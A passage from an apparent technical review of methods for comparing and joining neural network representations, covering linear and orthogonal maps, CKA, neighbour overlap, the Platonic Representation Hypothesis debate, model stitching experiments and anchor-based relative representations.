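| Orthogonal | (0.16, 0.99) and (−0.99, 0.16) | 1.83 |

The orthogonal map rotates the data roughly correctly but cannot stretch it. Adding a scaling factor improves the fit, but a single factor can't match both a direction that doubles and one that stays the same. Ridge only makes the fit worse here because the data contain no noise. The rank-one map has a smaller error than the orthogonal map even though it puts every output on a single line, so a smaller error doesn't always mean a more useful map.

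The perfect least-squares score is informative because the matrix has only four adjustable numbers and has to match six target coordinates. Adding a constant vector would give six adjustable numbers, and the resulting affine map could send these three points to any three targets.

### Testing on held-out inputs

A common measure of fit is *R*², the share of the receiver's variance that the map predicts:

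*R*² = 1 − ‖*AM* − *B*‖² / ‖*B*‖²

Here *A* and *B* contain the test inputs, minus the training averages. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always returns the average vector scores about 0. An overfitted map can score below 0. Kornblith and colleagues include *R*² among their similarity scores, but they compute it on the same inputs they use to fit the map. Computed this way, *R*² can't be negative, and it rises with the number of neurons.

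*R*² gives most weight to high-variance directions. If a direction accounts for 1% of the variance, a map that loses it completely can still score 0.99, even if the receiver depends heavily on that direction. Retrieval scores have a similar weakness, since vectors can be good enough to find the right text but still fail when a language model computes with them.

### A rotation or an arbitrary matrix?

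Least squares always fits the training pairs at least as well as a rotation, but it doesn't always work better in practice. Maystre and colleagues tested this on text search, using one model to embed the documents and another to embed the queries. Search across models failed almost completely without a map but worked with an orthogonal one. On two of the three tasks, a stronger query model often gave much better results than using the weak document model for both.

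The orthogonal map consistently beat the unrestricted matrix in these upgrades. Maystre and colleagues suggest that the orthogonal map preserves distinctions in the stronger model's vectors, while least squares discards those that don't help predict the weaker model's vectors. When the query model was the weaker one, the unrestricted matrix sometimes did better. In convolutional networks trained from different random starts, Csiszárik and colleagues found the two kinds of map equally accurate in later layers.

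Maystre and colleagues also prove when a rotation must work. For every pair of inputs, compare the dot product of their two vectors in one network with the dot product in the other. If the root-mean-square difference is at most δ and the vectors have *D* entries, then the best orthogonal map satisfies

average squared distance between mapped and true vectors ≤ √(2*D*) × δ

For *D* = 768 the factor is about 39. Unit vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2, so the guarantee is informative only if δ is below about 0.05. Real pairs of models did much better than this worst case.

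### Scores that need no fitted map

The theorem suggests comparing dot products directly, without fitting anything. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, does this. After centring the columns,

CKA = ‖*B*ᵀ*A*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ × ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖)

Like other forms of kernel alignment, CKA compares the two networks' tables of dot products, using their cosine similarity. It lies between 0 and 1, and rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation doesn't change it. If CKA equals 1, a rotation with one scaling factor and a shift matches the two representations exactly on the inputs used.

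An arbitrary invertible matrix does change CKA. In the worked example, CKA is only 0.91 although a matrix maps *A* onto *B* without error. CKA can fall much further. If a source varies equally in 100 unrelated directions, and the receiver is identical except that it stretches one direction tenfold, CKA is about 0.20, although least squares would still find a perfect map.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information than CKA. For each input, it lists the *k* inputs with the closest vectors in each network and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, so it stays the same under any change, even a nonlinear one, that leaves each input with the same *k* neighbours.

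Both scores are above zero for unrelated networks. If one shuffles the rows of *B*, so that each vector belongs to the wrong input, the expected neighbour overlap among *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1). For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected value as

√(*d*ₐ*d*ᵦ) / (*n* − 1)

where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension is close to 1 if a single direction has nearly all the variance, and equals the number of directions if they share it equally. In the worked example, this chance level is 0.73, so a CKA of 0.91 on three inputs is much less impressive than it looks.

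### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These scores are the main evidence for Huh and co-authors' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared model of the world as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed each image, a language model processed its caption, and Huh and co-authors computed the neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

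In Koepke and colleagues' replication, the language model OpenLLaMA and the vision model DINOv2 had an overlap score of 0.135, which means that they shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the upward trend comes from how the scores are computed. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers to compare, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, even if all of them are noise.

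Their correction uses shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions at random, recompute the score and repeat this many times. Let τ be the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score *s* then becomes

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

For example, if *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. When *s* is the maximum over all pairs of layers, they recompute that maximum after every shuffle, so τ also includes the increase that comes just from having more layers to compare.

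Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the orthogonal Procrustes error, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares distances only between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

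### Local against global, or order against distance?

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated these two properties in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by using a global score that ignores distances. The score counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

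You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. At a strict setting, where a 10% difference in length cut the weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%, and the trend with model size weakened. This suggests that the models share an ordering of their inputs at both scales, but not the distances between them.

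Shi and colleagues weaken the global part of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree overlap also mostly measures local similarity.

They also question whether calibration removes the trend in CKA. The threshold τ for the best pair of layers depends largely on the layer with the highest effective dimension, even if the best match is elsewhere in the network. In the first LLaMA family, which supplied only three models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

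The trend in neighbour overlap also depends on how the activations are prepared. Huh and co-authors clip extreme activations before comparing vectors. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, removing this step changed the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. Because such a small change reverses these trends, they are weak evidence for or against convergence.

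### Agreement between networks of the same kind

All these tests compare images with text, which is harder than comparing two networks that take the same kind of input. When Koepke and colleagues raised the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, an image's neighbours may show a car in the same pose, while its caption's neighbours describe the same model of car. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

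When *k* grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore match in broad categories but not in finer order. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast on up to 16,384 images. They also compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different random starts, and the overlap within these pairs hardly changed as the collection grew.

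Part of the gap between images and text comes from the data and the training objective. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that noise lowers CKA. The measured value is the alignment of the underlying representations multiplied by a reliability factor for each kind of data. Terse captions, which leave out much of the image, could have a similar effect. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though alignment stays well below that between two models of the same kind.

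Factors other than size can also improve alignment. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained without next-token prediction, aligned better with vision models than a language model with 72 billion did.

### What the scores imply for a single matrix

A single matrix may fail if two networks give each input the same neighbours but place the inputs at different distances. Suppose the source arranges 1,000 inputs evenly along a straight line, and the receiver bends the line into a circle with a small gap. Each input keeps the same ten neighbours, so the neighbour overlap is perfect. But a linear or affine map can only turn a line into another line, and the best such map explains about 30% of the receiver's variance. A separate matrix for each short stretch of the line would work well, as would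 a nonlinear map.

A matrix can translate well between two networks even when their CKA is low, because CKA penalises stretching. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, whose layers only multiply by matrices. They prove that the best solutions for the same data differ only by an invertible matrix, which therefore translates perfectly between them. But when they trained these networks from different random starts, with unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs met their thresholds for agreement in neighbours, distances or CKA. The starting weights determined how much each network stretched its representation, and more data did not remove the difference.

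With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and enough data, the representations of two runs differed only by a rotation. In image classifiers, weight decay also made distances in the final representation more similar across runs. A rotation is therefore more likely to be enough if both networks were trained with weight decay. However, real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and several of its predictions failed for them.

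The published scores for vision and language models don't show whether a matrix could map one model's representations to the other's. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models' distances differ only by a distortion that applies to all pairs of inputs alike, as they would if one model compressed all long distances. Fitting any rising curve to the squared distances, rather than a straight line, explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement, so the disagreement is specific to particular pairs. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others would cause this kind of disagreement, but so would real differences in what the two models represent.

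Comparing fits can distinguish these possibilities. If least squares predicts held-out vectors well and a rotation does not, the networks differ mainly by stretching. If both fail but fitting a separate matrix to each group of inputs succeeds, the relation is probably nonlinear. If even a flexible nonlinear map fails on new inputs despite plenty of training pairs, the source's vectors probably lack information that the receiver's vectors contain.

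## Testing the map by joining two networks

A high *R*² doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the mapped vectors, so the next step is to connect the source's lower layers to the receiver's upper layers and count the combined network's mistakes. The weights in both halves stay fixed, and the only part to fit is a small layer between them, called the stitch.

### The stitched network and its penalty

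As before, *a*(*x*) is the source's vector for the input *x*, *b*(*x*) is the receiver's own vector and *T* is the map. Let *U* stand for all the receiver's layers above the join. The intact receiver computes *U*(*b*(*x*)), and the stitched network computes *U*(*T*(*a*(*x*))). Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = (lowest error of *U*(*T*(*a*(*x*))) over all allowed maps *T*) − (error of *U*(*b*(*x*)))

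If the receiver misclassifies 8% of test images and the stitched network misclassifies 11%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A negative penalty means the stitched network is more accurate than the intact receiver. Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. In this example, it is 0.89/0.92, or about 0.97.

In practice, one fits *T* on training images and measures its error on test images. The fit may produce a poor *T* even though a better one exists, so the measured error can be higher than the lowest error over all maps. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted stitches from 50 random starting matrices and from 50 least-squares solutions. Training from a random start sometimes got stuck, while training from a least-squares start consistently worked well. A failed stitch is therefore weak evidence of incompatibility unless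 the fit had a good starting point.

The penalty is easier to interpret than a score like CKA because it is measured in the task's own units. It is also unaffected by differences that are irrelevant to the receiver. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a representation with 1,000 extra entries of random noise. The noise lowers CKA, but a stitch can give those entries zero weight.

### Where to join, and with what kind of matrix

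A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions, with a vector of channel activations at each position. The usual stitch for such layers is a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the vector at every position by the same matrix. For a CIFAR-10 image, the early layers of the image classifier ResNet-18 each produce 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, or 65,536 activations. An unrestricted matrix between two such layers would have about 4.3 billion entries, while the matrix in a 1×1 convolution has 4,096.

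This stitch also can't move information from one position to another. An orthogonal matrix over the whole layer could undo a scrambling of the positions in the source's grid, but a 1×1 convolution could not. Bansal and colleagues consider this limit an advantage, because scrambling destroys the spatial structure of the image. For a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, they applied the same 768×768 matrix to every token's vector. They also tried convolutions that combine up to 9×9 neighbouring positions, and found that the size hardly affected the error.

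Most studies join corresponding layers of two networks with the same architecture. A 1×1 convolution can then merge with the weights of a neighbouring layer, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals. In ResNets, researchers usually place the join between blocks, which are groups of layers whose output is added to their input. If the grids differ in size, the stitch also has to resize them.

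### Two ways to fit the stitch

Direct matching fits *T* to the receiver's own vectors, usually with the least-squares formula given earlier. It needs no labels and doesn't use the receiver's upper layers. Task-loss matching runs each training image through the stitched network, computes the classification loss, and traces the error back through the frozen receiver to adjust *T* alone. The target can be the image's true label or the intact receiver's output probabilities.

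The two methods can disagree because direct matching weighs errors only by their size. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with ReLU in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*. Suppose the networks are joined just before a ReLU. If a neuron's activation should be −1 but the map produces −5, the squared error is 16, yet ReLU turns both values into 0. If the activation should be 0.5 but the map produces −0.5, the squared error is only 1, but ReLU outputs 0 instead of 0.5. Direct matching would penalize the first error more, even though it has no effect after the ReLU.

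### The first vision experiments

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi used 1×1 convolutions to join convolutional networks, and the joined networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. Early layers sometimes worked even when they came from a network trained on a different task. For example, Bansal and colleagues report that early layers trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier.

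In 2021 Bansal and colleagues used this to test broadly whether good networks have similar internals. They used task-loss matching for all their stitches. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Difference between source and receiver | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Six architectures on CIFAR-10 | Penalty of at most about 3 points at every layer |
| Training without labels or with them | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Penalty of at most about 5 points |
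| Coarse or partly random labels for the source | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | First half of the source's layers as good as the receiver's own |
| 25,000 training images against 10,000 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Stitched network beats the receiver |
| Wide source, narrow receiver | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Stitched network beats the receiver, but not in the reverse direction |

The six architectures in the first row included a five-layer convolutional network, a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. The result also held when the two networks trained on sets with no images in common. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost any two networks from the same training procedure can be stitched at every layer with little loss, a property they call stitching connectivity.

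In the second row, the receiver learned from labelled images, while the sources learned from unlabelled images by three different methods and used labels only for their final classifier. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Most of the difference measured by CKA was therefore irrelevant to the receiver's classification.

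The one exception to the third row is a source trained on entirely random labels, where even the early layers were worse than the receiver's. When the source had been trained only to tell animals from objects, the first half of its layers still worked for a receiver that had to distinguish ten classes.

When Bansal and colleagues used an untrained source as a control, the penalty was high at later layers but low at early ones, so a good stitch in the first few layers is weak evidence of what training has produced. The receiver also has to stay frozen, because when they retrained all the upper layers on top of frozen lower ones, an untrained source could do about as well as a trained one.

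Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting the stitch. They used a ten-layer convolutional network called Tiny-10 and a ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. For each architecture, they joined two networks that had started from different random weights and averaged the results over ten runs.

Without any map, the stitched ResNet-20 had an average cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) of 4.69, measured against the intact receiver's probabilities. Giving all ten classes the same probability would have scored ln 10, or about 2.30, so the unmapped vectors led to confident wrong answers.

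With task-loss matching, ResNet-20 recovered nearly all its accuracy at most layers, and Tiny-10 lost little. The worst stitch, after the first layer of ResNet-20, reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did much worse overall and failed completely at several layers, though it worked fairly well in a stretch of ResNet-20's early and middle blocks and at almost every layer of Tiny-10. Wider versions of ResNet-20 were easier to stitch.

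The networks in these experiments had no common checkpoint, and the stitch was a single affine map of the channels. Such experiments can provide evidence that compatibility does not require shared ancestry. But the best results come from stitches fitted to the task, which need not reproduce the receiving network's own vectors.

Csiszárik and colleagues noticed this themselves when they started from the least-squares solution and continued with task-loss matching. As the stitched network improved, the *R*² between mapped and true vectors fell. A decrease was inevitable because least squares already gives the highest *R*² on the training data, but the receiver did better with vectors that were further from its own. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and added a penalty for high CKA between the stitched and original vectors. CKA dropped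 below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

### Distant layers that fit too well

If a good stitch means that two layers do the same job, a layer should stitch well only to its counterpart and perhaps the layers next to it. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this on 16 small ResNets, each with 10 to 18 layers and over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the source to every block of the receiver, resizing the grids where necessary.

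The stitched network was accurate whenever the source layer was at the same relative depth as the receiving layer or deeper, even if the two were far apart. For example, the last block of one network could feed the first block of another. Stitching from an early layer to a much later one failed. The same pattern appeared between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34. Stitches to or from untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitch was not powerful enough to solve the task on its own.

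Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The later layers of a classifier may hold little more than the class of the image, so a stitch only has to pass on the class. Or the stitch may produce vectors unlike any the receiver normally handles, which happen to give the right answers. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched vectors were from the receiver's own. Vectors from task-trained stitches were usually further away than those from stitches trained to minimise distance, but the gap was smaller than they had expected, and they left the question open.

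In December 2024, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity published a more sensitive test in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They then applied the detectors to the stitched vectors. A score of 0.5 means the detector separates stitched vectors from normal ones no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

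Their clearest results come from stitching a ResNet-18 to itself. A task-trained stitch from block 8, the last, to block 1 gave 100% of the original accuracy, to the nearest percent, with a detector score of 1.00. All the stitched vectors were abnormal, yet the receiver classified them as accurately as its own. Stitching block 1 to itself gave the same accuracy with a detector score of 0.55. Stitching block 1 to block 8, which skips most of the network, gave only 40% of the original accuracy.

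Training on the task could move a stitch away from the identity map even when the stitch joined a block to itself. For block 6, the detector score was 0.89, although the identity map was available and would have been perfect.

Balogh and Jelasity also asked how often each method correctly identifies a layer. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks with the same architecture, every layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position.

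| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | Transformer, same network | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitch | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct stitch, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66.4% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Direct stitch, judged by distance | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

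Task-loss matching does badly, but this test exaggerates how badly because many pairs of layers in the ResNet reached a relative accuracy of 1.00, so the choice of the most similar layer can depend on a fraction of a percent. Every method has trouble matching layers between two transformers (last column), where even direct matching judged by accuracy was barely better than guessing. Neighbouring transformer layers may be so alike that the test has no clear right answer.

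Direct matching did well on the other check. When a direct stitch gave high accuracy, the detector classified its vectors as normal. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching for measuring similarity, and task-loss matching for showing that two layers are *not* compatible, since a stitch that fails even when trained on the task is unlikely to succeed any other way.

They backed this up by testing whether similarity scores track useful information. They compressed a layer's vectors to fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded how much accuracy a linear classifier lost on the compressed vectors. A good similarity score should fall as accuracy falls. Across three datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between score and accuracy was 0.67 to 0.81 for direct stitches and 0.49 to 0.78 for CKA.

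### Networks that rely on different information

A stitch may also succeed between networks that rely on different features. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the digit.

The receiver was trained on digits with random background colours, so it had to use shape. One source was trained to name the background colour behind random digits. Smith and colleagues fitted a task-loss stitch between the two networks on images where colour and digit agree. The stitched network beat the intact receiver at every layer they tried. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible even though one recognised shapes and the other colours.

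The source might still have carried some information about shape that it didn't need. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by using a source trained only on plain colours and a receiver trained on ordinary grey digits, and by fitting and testing the stitch on plain colours. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every layer.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the source network's output with synthetic data. They drew one random vector for each of the ten classes and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The receiver classified these well through a stitch. An affine map can usually move ten cluster centres wherever the receiver needs them, which makes this result less surprising, at least near the final layer. Accuracy fell when they made the clusters wide enough to overlap.

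The table shows the results of repeating the tests on larger networks. It gives the accuracy of stitched ResNet-50s at six joining points, from the earliest to the last. The network labelled "Stylized" was trained on ImageNet pictures altered to have misleading textures, which forced it to rely on shape.

| Source → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
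| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

In the second row, the receiver had learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from pictures of their songs, and the stitch assigned each of ten ImageNet classes to one kind of bird. The stitched network beat the birdsong network's baseline only at the last joining point. At joining points in the first half of the network, it classified at most a quarter of the images correctly, compared with a tenth for guessing. Success is therefore least informative near the end of a classifier, where the source has already sorted its inputs into classes. Real data is less likely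 to produce a misleading success at an early or middle layer, though clustered noise did so from the third joining point on.

The experiments with plain colours, noise and birdsong fit the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned. Bansal and colleagues didn't use stitching that way, so a defender of the method could set those results aside. The first colour experiment is harder to dismiss, because both networks could do the task on which the stitch was fitted and tested. The receiver kept its accuracy, so the pair was functionally compatible on those images, but this doesn't show that the two networks represent the images alike. The compatibility would probably disappear on digits with the wrong background colour, since the stitch could learn to turn each colour into the corresponding digit.

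Smith and colleagues also question what a negative penalty shows. When a stitched network beats the receiver, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the source has the better lower layers. But Smith and colleagues found that stitching the shape network into the colour network also beat the receiver at some layers, and the two networks can't each be better than the other. Even stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so the stitch itself must have contributed to the gain. This could explain part of the gain that Bansal and colleagues saw with sources trained on more data, but it doesn't easily explain why wide sources helped narrow receivers while narrow sources did not help wide ones.

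In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The stitch learned the shifted labels too, especially at later layers. No part of the original network had been trained to label a 7 as an 8, so the stitch, a single matrix, did part of the classification.

### Matching the receiver's later layers

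Direct matching avoids some of these problems, but it can spend its effort on errors that don't matter. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, proposed a compromise. Their method sends the mapped vector through the receiver and compares the activations at every later layer, except the output, with those the receiver would normally have. Let *b*ₗ(*x*) be the receiver's normal activations at layer *l* and *c*ₗ(*x*) its activations in the stitched network. The stitch minimises the average over layers of

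‖*c*ₗ(*x*) − *b*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*b*ₗ(*x*)‖

Dividing by the size of the normal activations keeps layers with large activations from dominating. An error that the next ReLU removes counts only at the join, while one that grows as it moves up the network counts at every layer. The output layer is left out so that the stitch doesn't learn from the answers.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the new method on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Ordinary networks are not trained on such images and are easily fooled by them. When they fitted a task-loss stitch between two ordinary networks using only adversarial examples, the stitched network classified these images more accurately than either original network, but it lost accuracy on normal images. The stitch had created an ability instead of transferring one. Direct matching and the new method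 did not create this ability, and the new method generally gave more accurate stitched networks than direct matching.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had been unfair to direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity had fitted their direct stitches on only 100 images. Fitting on the whole training set and updating the running averages that many networks use to rescale their activations both helped, and removed some of the apparent weakness of direct matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues then used their own method to re-examine the distant layers that stitch surprisingly well. They concluded that this similarity is a real property of the networks and not only a product of training on the task.

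The paper's 2026 revision, retitled *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, is less favourable to both remedies. It used one CIFAR-10 classifier as the receiver throughout. The sources were the receiver itself, a network from another random start, a network trained mainly without labels, and a network trained on images with a few coloured pixels that revealed the class. The last source had learned little except the pixels and did only slightly better than guessing on ordinary images. Yet on images with the pixels, every method gave it a high similarity score with the receiver in the deep layers. Direct matching and matching of later layers failed in the same way as task-loss matching.

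Part of the reason is probably the same as for the random clusters. Once each class forms a tight cluster, a matrix can map one network's clusters onto the other's, regardless of what information each network used to form them.

The revised paper also used coloured patterns that neither network had seen in training, adding them only to the images for fitting and testing the stitch. The source had trained on ImageNet and the receiver on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that all the usual methods relied on these patterns. When they swapped the patterns between classes in the test images, the stitched network agreed with the receiver less often.

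Their remedy is to construct pairs of different images to which the source gives nearly the same vector. They fit the stitch on these images, using the receiver's own response to each image as the target. For instance, a source that uses only coloured pixels might give the same vector to a cat and to a meaningless picture with the cat's pixels. The receiver responds to the two quite differently, so a stitch fitted to its response to the meaningless picture will send the source's vector for a real cat to the wrong place, and the stitched network will fail.

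With this method, similarity between the pixel-reading source and the receiver fell to chance. Similarity declined more gradually for the network trained mainly without labels, and most gradually for the one that differed only in its random start. In most cases, the method also stopped the stitch from exploiting unseen patterns. The method works when the targets come from direct matching, matching of later layers, or the receiver's probabilities, but not when they are true labels, because labels don't depend on how the receiver responds.

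This standard is stricter than functional compatibility because the receiver must also ignore what the source ignores. A translator between two networks can sometimes work without this. The results also cover only image classifiers. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so we can't check which method measures it best.

### Controls for a new pair of networks

A sensible order is to fit the stitch by direct matching first, record the penalty at several depths, and then continue from that solution with task-loss matching. If the direct stitch already works in the middle layers, the two networks probably represent the inputs in similar ways. If only the task-trained stitch works, the receiver can use the source's information, but the stitch may have done some of the work. If both fail from a good starting point, an affine map is probably too simple for the pair. These controls help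 to tell the cases apart:

1. Replace the source with an untrained network of the same architecture, and fit the stitch in the same way. What counts at each layer is how much better the trained source does. A second baseline is the receiver stitched to itself, which shows how much accuracy the stitch can add without any help from another network.

2. Shuffle the pairs. If the source's vector for one image is matched with the receiver's vector for a random other image, a direct stitch learns little more than the average vector, and accuracy should fall to chance. It is more revealing to shuffle only within classes, so that the vector for one cat is paired with the vector for another. If the stitch works as well as before, it carries the class and nothing finer. For a task-loss stitch, shuffling the labels at random plays the role of the first test.

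3. Test on held-out inputs, and include some that break likely shortcuts. Ordinary test images share the accidental regularities of the training images, so they can't reveal a stitch that depends on them. Swapping a suspicious cue between classes, as Athanasiadis and colleagues did with their coloured patterns, can.

4. Compare the receiver's activations with its normal ones, both at the join and in later layers. A trained detector is the most sensitive tool, but it is expensive: Balogh and Jelasity used more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor for all their experiments. A cheaper first check is to compare the average and spread of each neuron's activation with and without the stitch.

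5. Stitch in both directions. If only one direction works, the network that works as a source may hold information that the other lacks. If both directions beat their receivers, the gains come at least partly from the stitches, and neither network has been shown to be better.

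## Using shared reference examples instead of a fitted map

A fitted stitch works for only one pair of networks. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) avoids fitting one by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If the angles between vectors are the same in two networks, these similarities are also the same, even if the networks use different coordinates.

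### Similarities as coordinates

The first step is to choose *k* anchors, for example 300 images, and run them through the network. An input's relative representation is then the list of cosine similarities between its own vector and the vectors of the anchors *z*₁ to *z*ₖ:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*a*(*x*), *a*(*z*₁)), …, cos(*a*(*x*), *a*(*z*ₖ)))

The other network computes its own list from the same anchors in the same order. Both lists have *k* entries, even if the networks' layers differ in width.

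The cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. An orthogonal map *Q* preserves dot products, and therefore lengths, because (*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *u*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qv* = *u*·*v*. Multiplying all vectors by a positive number *c* multiplies both the dot product and the product of the lengths by *c*², so the cosine stays the same. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling therefore leave the relative representation unchanged.

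For example, suppose the anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input has the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. The relative representation is the input's cosine similarity to each anchor, (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). Rotating everything by 90 degrees moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input to (−4, 3), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. If the second network instead stretches the first axis by 2, the anchors become (2, 0) and (0, 1), the input becomes (6, 4), and the relative representation changes to about (0.83, 0.55). The method can therefore fail when networks differ by a general linear map.

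Shifting the vectors also changes the result. For example, adding (1, 1) to all three original vectors gives about (0.91, 0.98). Subtracting the average vector first solves this problem, and Moschella and colleagues note that many networks already approximately centre their vectors.

The method discards a vector's length, and with fewer anchors than dimensions, it can also give the same cosines to vectors that point in different directions. It scales each vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a matrix whose rows are the anchors' vectors, also scaled to length 1. So each network still has a matrix, but it comes from that network's own anchor vectors rather than from a fit to another network.

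### Words and citation graphs

Moschella and colleagues first tested this on FastText and Word2Vec, two older methods that assign a fixed vector to each word. The two models were trained on different text. They used 300 random words as anchors and compared the vectors of about 20,000 words in both models' vocabularies.

The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after it. Searching one model's relative vectors for the word closest to a given vector from the other gave a mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct word's position, of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. This is stronger evidence than the cosine, because vectors of unrelated words could also have a high cosine after the conversion. The finer structure matched less well, with only about five or six of a word's ten nearest neighbours in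 one model also among its ten nearest in the other.

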